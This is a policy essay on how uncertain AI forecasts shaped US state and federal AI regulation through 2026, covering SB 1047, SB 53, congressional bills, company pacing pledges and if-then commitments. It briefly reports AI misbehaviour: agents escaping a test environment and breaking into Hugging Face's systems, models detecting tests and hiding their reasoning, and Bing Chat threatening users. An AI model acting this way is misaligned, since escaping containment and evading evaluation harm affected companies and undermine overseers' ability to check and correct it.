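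In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues relied on that year's edition of the International AI Safety Report for their account of how AI might progress. That edition found that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming years, with partial evidence for all three views. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues still consider a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration plausible up to 2030, so a legislature that insisted on expert agreement before passing a law would still be waiting for it.

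The group instead broadened what counts as evidence to include modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which experts try to make a system fail, as well as observed harm. The report points out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. The analogy fits some AI risks better than others, because physicists understand nuclear explosions far better than anyone understands how an AI system might escape human control.

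One of the report's historical cases is the internet. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, although researchers were already warning about weak security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the connected machines, but it spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. By the time companies and the public depended on the internet, the weaknesses were built in and expensive to remove, which is the problem Collingridge described. But the same early choices made the internet very useful, so stricter rules in the 1970s could have prevented some of the benefits along with the harm.

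The other two main cases are tobacco and the energy industry's research on climate change. In all three, the warnings came true. The report also briefly covers pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belt rules, all of which worked. None of its cases resembles the unneeded nuclear plants of the Pacific Northwest, so they are better evidence that early action can help than of how often it does.

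Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which developers publish more about their safety practices, independent experts check the developers' claims, the law protects employees who report dangers, and governments collect reports of harm.

The evidence of danger had also grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic released a model with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both findings came from the companies' own reports, which supports the argument that companies already disclose a good deal voluntarily, but also shows how much a government depends on their willingness to disclose.

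### What survived in SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took up many of the group's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
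| Safety plan | Must show how the developer will take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Must describe how the developer handles catastrophic risk; the developer sets the standard and has to keep to it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments |
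| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine on a developer | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's fines for the cheapest model it covered would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state could have imposed them only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's fines are much smaller, but the state can impose them on a large developer for failing to publish its safety plan or to follow it, even if nobody gets hurt.

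The starting date for audits changed several times. In June 2024 a committee proposed starting them in 2028, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, and the final text of that bill moved the date up to 2026. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at 2030, but legislators then removed the audits. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. The committee said such changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The expert group had supported independent checks, so negotiation explains the removal of the audits better than evidence does.

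SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. The theft of a model would have counted under SB 1047 if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but it now counts only if it leads to death or injury. The state will therefore hear about fewer near misses, which are the most useful reports for preventing the first disaster.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. The new law keeps the 10²⁶ computing threshold and reserves its stricter duties for companies with high revenue, although the expert group had advised against thresholds based on company size. Business groups pointed this out, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build powerful models. SB 53 is also harder to update, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have revised the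 computing threshold every year from 2027.

When Newsom signed SB 53, the three leaders of the expert group said it "moves us towards" their principles (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Anthropic had supported the bill and contrasted it with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

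#### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The version awaiting the governor's decision that September gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

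In 2025, California's SB 813 proposed independent organisations that could certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. An audit requirement achieves little if nobody is qualified to do the audits. Preparing auditors before requiring audits therefore resembles the Northwest's plan to license a power plant before deciding to build it. All these state laws remain exposed to federal attempts to override them.

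### Laws that produce evidence

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early on limited evidence and waiting too long for more. The California report and the committee's analysis of SB 53 both mention this dilemma and quote the Safety Report's warning that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if AI capabilities improve in sudden leaps.

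Casper and colleagues argue that this dilemma is much less severe for some laws than for others. They distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process regulation*, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a label, because the label helps reduce that ignorance.

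The paper proposes 15 goals for laws of this kind. Developers might have to register their most advanced models with the government, assess the risks and let outsiders assess them too, monitor their models after release, and report serious incidents. Other goals include protecting whistleblowers and documenting how a developer would shut a model down. None of the goals requires lawmakers to decide in advance which risk is the most serious. By the paper's count, the United States had fully met only one goal at the national level as of February 2025, by having a government institute for AI safety.

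Their case against waiting is that much of the missing evidence will not appear by itself. In 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because opponents can use the documents in court. And a good safety record may only mean that a rare disaster hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

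A legislature that waits for evidence before requiring companies to report incidents may have to wait longer for that evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI developers have ten serious near misses a year and voluntarily disclose one of them. A legislature that wants to see five before it acts will wait five years. If the law requires reports and developers comply in eight cases out of ten, it will have five cases in less than eight months. Mandatory reporting could also help the sceptics, because if there are no near misses, an empty register is good evidence that the fears are exaggerated. A lack of voluntary reports is very weak evidence of that.

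Casper and his co-authors are less convincing about the drawbacks of these laws. They call the harm of making some companies register unnecessarily "practically negligible". That may be true of registration, but their list also includes independent risk assessments, which could hold up a product for months if qualified assessors are scarce, so that process regulation works much like a temporary ban. Developers may take more care if courts can read their documents, as Casper and his co-authors hope, but they would also have a reason to write vaguely or avoid tests that could produce awkward results.

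They reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. They also reject the worry that information from these laws will lead to stricter ones. If it does, they say, it will be because lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

### Laws that miss their target

Other researchers want strong evidence before governments make commitments that are hard to reverse. Casper and his co-authors quote several of them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from AGI, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only once people understand AI's *marginal risk*, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that highly committal policies should meet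 a high standard of evidence. (Five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose, according to Casper and his co-authors, who treat this as a warning sign. It doesn't make the argument wrong.)

This position is compatible with much of the case for process regulation. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends publication and incident reports because the evidence is weak. It is harder to agree on which measures count as highly committal.

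SB 1047 shows how a law about future AI can cover the wrong models. Its threshold was based on the computing power used to train a model. Within months of the veto, developers were improving models by giving them more computing power while they answered questions, and DeepSeek's R1 showed that a given level of performance could be reached with less computing power than before. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed to train a model with some dangerous ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model with that ability that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year would fall under the law, but an equally capable one trained next year would take only 0.5 × 10²⁶ and escape it. The law would then miss some dangerous models while still burdening harmless ones that took more computing power to train.

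A rule can also favour established companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year regardless of a company's size, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, 1% for one that earns $500 million, and 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. A large company might welcome a rule that its smaller competitors cannot afford. Bommasani and colleagues therefore warn against burdensome requirements that unfairly help incumbents. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by exempting smaller companies from its main duties, but this creates the gap that business groups complained about, because any revenue threshold that exempts small companies also exempts any dangerous models they build.

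The business groups that opposed SB 53 made both arguments, saying that the law should cover risky models from small developers and that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive. Each point is reasonable by itself, but extending the law to small developers would expose the companies least able to pay to the same fines. The groups also wanted less disclosure and at least 60 days to correct violations. Meeting all their demands would have produced a law that covered more companies with weaker requirements.

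### Was the veto a stall or a useful delay?

The veto delayed policy, which was not necessarily a mistake. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they are enacted, so the measures common to both bills started in 2026 instead of 2025.

Newsom's conduct during that year counts in his favour. He commissioned a study immediately, chose experts with different backgrounds, and signed a bill within weeks of the Legislature passing it. The tobacco industry, by contrast, called for research as a "holding strategy", with no intention of acting on it. During the delay, DeepSeek also exposed a weakness in SB 1047 by strengthening his objection to thresholds based on size. And weak evidence can be a good reason to wait before adopting substantive regulation, such as a ban on releasing certain models.

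But Newsom also blocked measures that would have produced the evidence he wanted. SB 1047 required incident reports and published safety plans and protected whistleblowers, and SB 53 later included versions of all three. These measures could have been justified without the expert report. A California governor cannot strike individual provisions from a policy bill, so in September Newsom had to accept or reject the whole bill. He could, however, have asked legislators earlier in the summer to drop the release ban, and Wiener says he did not.

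The outcome is also hard to explain as a response to new information. The evidence of danger grew between the two bills, which should have made an undecided legislature somewhat more willing to impose strict rules, but the second bill was weaker. Legislators may have learned that strict rules would fit badly, or they may have preferred a modest law to a second veto. The amendments that removed the audits and reduced the fines mostly support the second explanation.

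In the earlier model with two forecasters, SB 53 mainly raises the chance of a timely warning. It does less to increase the share of harm that a late response can avoid, because it neither requires developers to be able to shut down a model nor gives the state a new power to stop a release. With that model's invented numbers, and before counting the cost of the measures, better warnings alone reduced the expected loss from waiting by about a quarter, while better warnings and a much more effective response together reduced it by about two-thirds. People who expect slow progress can reasonably regard SB 53 as enough for now. For those who expect fast progress, the lack of a way to act on the warnings probably matters more than the year's delay.

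From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature an anonymised summary of the reported incidents every year. If the summaries contain few incidents, legislators will have to work out whether AI has been safe or whether the definition of an incident was too narrow to include the harm it caused.

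## Washington: how each side uses the uncertainty

People who agree about how fast AI is advancing can still want opposite policies. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo gave AI companies about a 50% chance of automating their own research by the end of 2028 and asked the government to intervene (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Five weeks later, President Donald Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, and that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches it brings (Hindustan Times, *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*). People who expect slower progress disagree about policy too.

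| | More restraint | Less restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Kokotajlo, September 2026: move computing power away from automating AI research | Trump, November 2026: build it and get rich from it |
| Slow progress | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025: make society more resilient and deal with present harms | David Sacks, August 2025: stop worrying about a runaway acceleration |

Kokotajlo worries mainly about who would check the work if AI systems did all the research. He told senators that people would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on explanations the AIs wrote. He also expects misbehaviour to become harder to spot. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting very good at hacking.

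He asked for far more openness about incidents inside AI companies, and for a cut in the computing power they use for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for research, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. If total computing power stayed the same, research would get a fifth as much as before and everything else 1.8 times as much. Progress would probably slow by less than a factor of five, because companies would drop their least promising experiments first.

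Trump gave no date, so he belongs in the fast row only because he treats superintelligence as within reach. He has argued that regulation could hamper the United States in its race with China, according to The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*. A forecast of faster progress strengthens this argument, since a lead of a few months matters more if AI improves a great deal in those months.

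Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow progress, want society to get better at absorbing and recovering from failures. The restraint they favor applies more to how people use AI than to how powerful it is. Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, treated the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 as evidence that the predicted take-off was not happening.

Some people don't fit the table well. Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, said AI systems could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down, so he saw little point in debating an AI "kill switch". But he did want mandatory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers fears of an AI takeover overblown. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster, quotes him as saying the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI". Someone with that worry could oppose strict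 rules on the most advanced models because only the largest companies could afford to comply.

Some campaigners for a pause say AI development is already too dangerous to continue, so a pause would be right whether AGI is two years away or ten. They also think a plan that needs revising after every new forecast is too fragile, and they find that predicted dates frighten newcomers and give sceptics something to quibble with.

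That works if the danger has already arrived. If it hasn't, the date matters because pausing too early needlessly delays medicines and other benefits. Starting the pause today would add two years of delay if AI becomes dangerous in two years, and 20 if it takes 20 years. Forecasts also help persuade people who don't yet take the risk seriously, including some in government, so other people worried about AI keep producing them.

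### From the moratorium to the accord

Congress's first major decision on AI was whether to block state laws. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes his executive order of 11 December 2025, in which he told a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

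The administration also opposed a bill from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a law much like California's SB 53, and a House committee passed it without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader, calling the bill "unfixable", and the Senate did not pass it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June by 69.5% to 30.5%, so his support for AI rules evidently did him little harm with Republican voters.

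In the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan looked for a compromise. Their draft would have preempted, or overridden, state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covered developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and barred states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

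That same month, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident alarmed lawmakers. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed.

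Trump dismissed the push for AI regulation, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

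#### The Senate talks

Senators from both parties were already negotiating a bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state laws. OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of a "partnership" with the companies.

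On 16 September a coalition of safety and consumer groups wrote to Senate leaders to say what they would accept. They asked Congress for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than any federal law. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation posted the letter (ARI, 2026). The groups did not mention a date for AGI and based their case on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

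Other proposals were simpler but got no further. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require developers to include a way to shut down their systems, but the Senate blocked his bill in September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

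Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord was easy to reach because it needed no votes in Congress and did not address the dispute over state laws. But the safety groups' main objection to earlier voluntary promises, that they constrain companies only as much as the companies allow, also applies to the accord.

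#### The election and the new Congress

AI became an important issue in the midterm elections of 3 November. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure doesn't show how many wanted limits on advanced models, because it also includes people angry about electricity bills or a data centre near their home. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the reasons for the voters' backlash.

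The new majority has not agreed on a plan. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that gave the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In a letter on the contest for Senate leader, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) asked for a special committee on AI and said Congress should consider banning recursive self-improvement. In the House, some future committee chairs lobbied against a special panel because it would take work from their own committees, an objection that does not depend on any view of AI timelines.

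### Companies that ask for limits and keep building

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main ones. Companies would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, the government could block unsafe ones, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and meet safety thresholds before going further.

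Later that day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) also quotes their argument that shared standards would keep cautious companies from losing out to less cautious ones.

Both companies are still building the technology they want the government to limit, but they may be sincere, as a simplified contest between two companies shows. The numbers are invented and represent how much the first company values each outcome, taking into account the danger it sees to the public.

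| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

The company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. If both reason this way, each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A law that binds both would solve the problem, so a company can honestly ask for one while it continues to race.

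Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless. Competitors have given him reason to worry. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Amazon introduced a model that anyone can download and modify.

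Self-interest could explain the same behaviour. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that regulation for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let established firms write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complained that Amodei discussed at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would regulate it.

A fast forecast helps such a company by giving lawmakers a reason to regulate and investors a reason to buy. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on 19 November, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports, and this essay was Amodei's first major one since then. The shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have expected the rules to help Anthropic, or thought six weeks too short to matter.

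#### What restraint has cost them

Both explanations predict that a company will ask for rules and keep building, so it is more useful to look at what the company gives up. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead that size, which is a real sacrifice if he is right about the race. But he acknowledges that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the delay. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) overstated the delay by reporting that Anthropic was halting the development of its most advanced models.

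Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, but of only 14 days. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, researchers who want to use the newest model to develop the next one would have to use the previous model instead about 12% of the time. That share rises to half with a 60-day wait and three-quarters with a 90-day wait. Anthropic has thus accepted a small part of the burden that it wants a law to impose on everyone. The example of the two companies suggests that a sincere company would do this, but an insincere one could also do it with little sacrifice.

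Amodei's position on state laws is better evidence of sincerity. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad preemption and presents his principles as a minimum. A company that only wanted convenient rules would have reason to prefer a single weak federal law. Mowshowitz still objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race. He thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against the company's interests.

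OpenAI's record is less clear. It supported the Senate talks that safety groups considered too soft. In November it repeated that AI companies should have to report signs of recursive self-improvement, and said that its own reporting did not mean it intended to pursue a fully automatic version. Yet it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That goal is compatible with the November statement if people continue to direct the research, but OpenAI currently decides how much direction is enough. It has also put more people on safety, and the documented time spent on that work rose by 77% between January and September.

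Kokotajlo proposed that outsiders test whether the companies are pacing themselves by checking whether their progress towards automating AI research slows down. He told the Senate that so far the companies had only talked about pacing themselves. The test is fair, but it requires access to the companies. Technical difficulties could also cause a slowdown, in which case the companies would get credit for restraint they hadn't shown.

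### How much of the stall the forecasts explain

We can test whether forecasts caused the stall by imagining that everyone in Washington accepted the same one. If everyone expected AI to automate its own research by 2028, people who want to beat China would still want to hurry, and the states would still defend their powers. If everyone expected slow progress, a ban on superintelligence would lose much of its appeal, but incident reports and independent audits would still have supporters because AI agents have already broken into real companies.

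The administration kept the same policy when its forecast changed. In August 2025 Sacks played down the danger because progress looked slower than the alarmists had predicted. In November 2026 Trump rejected restraint because superintelligence would make the country rich. Sacks and Trump are different people, so this doesn't show that anyone was insincere, but it is hard to argue that the policy depended on a slow forecast. Sanders also kept the same proposal from September to December while forecasts shortened.

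#### Votes and vetoes

Wiblin thinks overcoming a Senate filibuster is manageable but doubts that a strong bill could survive a presidential veto. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. By Wiblin's count, even if every Democrat supports a bill, it will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

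The veto can't explain everything, since no major AI safety bill reached Trump's desk in 2026. His party controlled both chambers and had little reason to send him one, though several Republican senators wanted action. Wiblin also notes that Congress can get around a veto by adding measures to must-pass bills, such as the annual defence bill, and by questioning company staff under oath. Hearings could be especially useful in a dispute about forecasts, because the companies hold much of the best evidence.

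#### The states' powers

Disagreement over state laws has complicated nearly every federal proposal. Industry wants one set of rules, while many state legislators from both parties want to keep their own. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The two sides debated in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, said conflicting requirements would be hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

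Forecasts do matter to this part of the dispute. During a three-year freeze, METR's time horizon would grow about 500-fold if it kept doubling every four months, and about 35-fold if it doubled every seven. Someone who expects AI to change the economy over decades may consider three years a short time to wait for a uniform law. Still, a legislator who cares about state powers would object to the freeze under either forecast.

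#### Lobbying

CCIA's main economic argument for overriding state laws is also a forecast. The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. More than 90% of the claimed saving therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how businesses will use AI. CCIA bases its case for fewer rules on optimism about AI, while Kokotajlo, in his testimony, based his case for more rules on a belief in rapid progress.

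Lobbying has had mixed success. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The industry also lost the 99–1 vote in the Senate. Private lobbying may have weakened or stopped other bills before they reached a vote, but public statements can't show how often.

#### Rivalry with China

People who accept both the fast forecast and the danger can still oppose restraint because of the race with China. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also cites the race to argue against a full pause. Critics answer that China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. The statistician Will Fithian proposes in Common Dreams that the United States stop training new frontier models and negotiate a deal with China.

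The administration's approval of chip sales to China makes the race a less convincing explanation for its policy. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. An official who expected a few months' lead to be decisive would be unlikely to want to supply those buyers, though a government might hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

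Congress has been more willing to act on chips. In November, after a scandal at Nvidia, Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding export restrictions to the defence bill. On 9 November the Senate also voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill with provisions to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The vote was only procedural, but it passed with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

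Congress can act on AI without settling the forecasts. But a limit on recursive self-improvement requires lawmakers to believe in a future danger, unlike bills on chips or electricity. Disagreement about the future may therefore make the most ambitious measures harder to pass, even if it isn't the main obstacle. Vice President JD Vance expressed doubt about a future danger in November, when he said the administration did not "see a crisis coming down" but had to be prepared for everything.

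### What changed when forecasts shortened

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November and led several forecasters to move their dates earlier. If forecasts were delaying policy, this should have changed some minds in Washington.

| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Rejects new guardrails | Supports superintelligence without reservation |
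| Amodei | Developers should slow down | The law should impose a 60- to 90-day wait |
| Altman | Agrees with Amodei and promises to admit evaluators | Wants limits on how far AI exceeds people |
| Trahan | A federal law should override state rules on audits and incidents | Stricter state rules should survive, and companies should face audits of self-improvement |
| Sanders | Ban superintelligence | Ban superintelligence |

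Trump wrote his post within about a day of METR's report, so it was probably not a response. The others who changed their positions mostly moved further in a direction they had already chosen. Trahan moved the most. According to Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her new version by the end of November.

These changes are hard to interpret because the election took place two days before METR published its report. Trahan's party had just won the House, which is enough to explain why she no longer needed to offer industry a freeze on stricter state laws. Her new rules on self-improvement are closer to the report's subject, but OpenAI had proposed similar reporting requirements before November. The report may have influenced what went into the bill, and the election improved its chances of passing.

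In November, technical failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the aviation authorities disrupted email, banking and flights. Sanders said such incidents could be the start of catastrophic breakdowns. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the homeland security secretary instead blamed ageing computer systems. It also reports a letter from Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds asking for stronger defences. Some of the pressure on Congress may have come from failures unrelated to AI.

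People who expected slow progress had reasons not to change their view. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, also showed weaknesses in judgement. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam continued to argue that the most influential charts exaggerated what AI could do in real work.

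Wiblin believes that the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more to win support in Congress than anything else. He doesn't measure their effect, but the timing is consistent with his view, since the companies' joint call, the Senate bills and the accord all came after the attack and before METR's report. He expects that only another event at least as shocking will change Trump's mind or produce a majority that can override him. Many of the legislators who then rushed to act would know little about AI, and an angry public might welcome rules that punished the companies whether or not they reduced the danger. So he wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think.

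## Rules that name a trigger in advance: the EU AI Act and company safety frameworks

Lawmakers could also agree now on what will happen if AI becomes dangerous, without setting a date. An *if-then commitment* is a promise of this kind. If an AI model has a certain capability, its developer must either have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

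People with rival forecasts can accept the same commitment to add safeguards if a dangerous capability appears. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never appear expects to pay for little beyond regular tests. If the safeguards would cost $100 million and a sceptic sees a 5% chance of ever needing them, the sceptic's expected cost is $5 million plus the cost of the tests.

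In 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. Their pledge, reprinted in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, included not developing or deploying a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. Transformer reported that several well-known researchers have proposed a similar blueprint for governments, which would match possible capabilities and harms to responses.

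### What the drafters have to choose

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A commitment has to specify what to measure, in this case how much the model helps someone who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. It also has to set a threshold, such as a better than 10% chance that this person would succeed.

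Then they have to choose the response. In the example, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably refuses to give such help, even to a determined user. It must also store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even keep it. Finally, somebody has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and the developer has an interest in the answer.

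Measurement is probably the hardest part. Researchers can give volunteers a model and set them laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests are quizzes that are much easier than making a weapon. A model that does badly on an easy quiz is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, and the developer needs a harder test to find out.

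Test results can mislead, because a model with a low score may do better with different prompts or extra tools, and a model with a high score may only have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer that makes the safeguards compulsory once tests suggest that the capability is near.

### How much forecasting a trigger still needs

The right size for the buffer depends on how fast AI is improving, so setting it still requires a forecast. In a hypothetical example, AI becomes dangerous when some measured ability reaches 64 times its present level, and the safeguards take 12 months to build. The ability reaches that level in month 24 if it doubles every 4 months, and in month 42 if it doubles every 7 months.

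For the safeguards to be ready exactly on time, the trigger must be set at $2^{-L/d}$ times the dangerous level, where $L$ is the lead time and $d$ is the doubling time. That fraction is one-eighth on the fast path and about 30% on the slow one.

| Rule | Fast path (danger in month 24) | Slow path (danger in month 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, from the fast forecast | Ready on time | Ready 18 months early |
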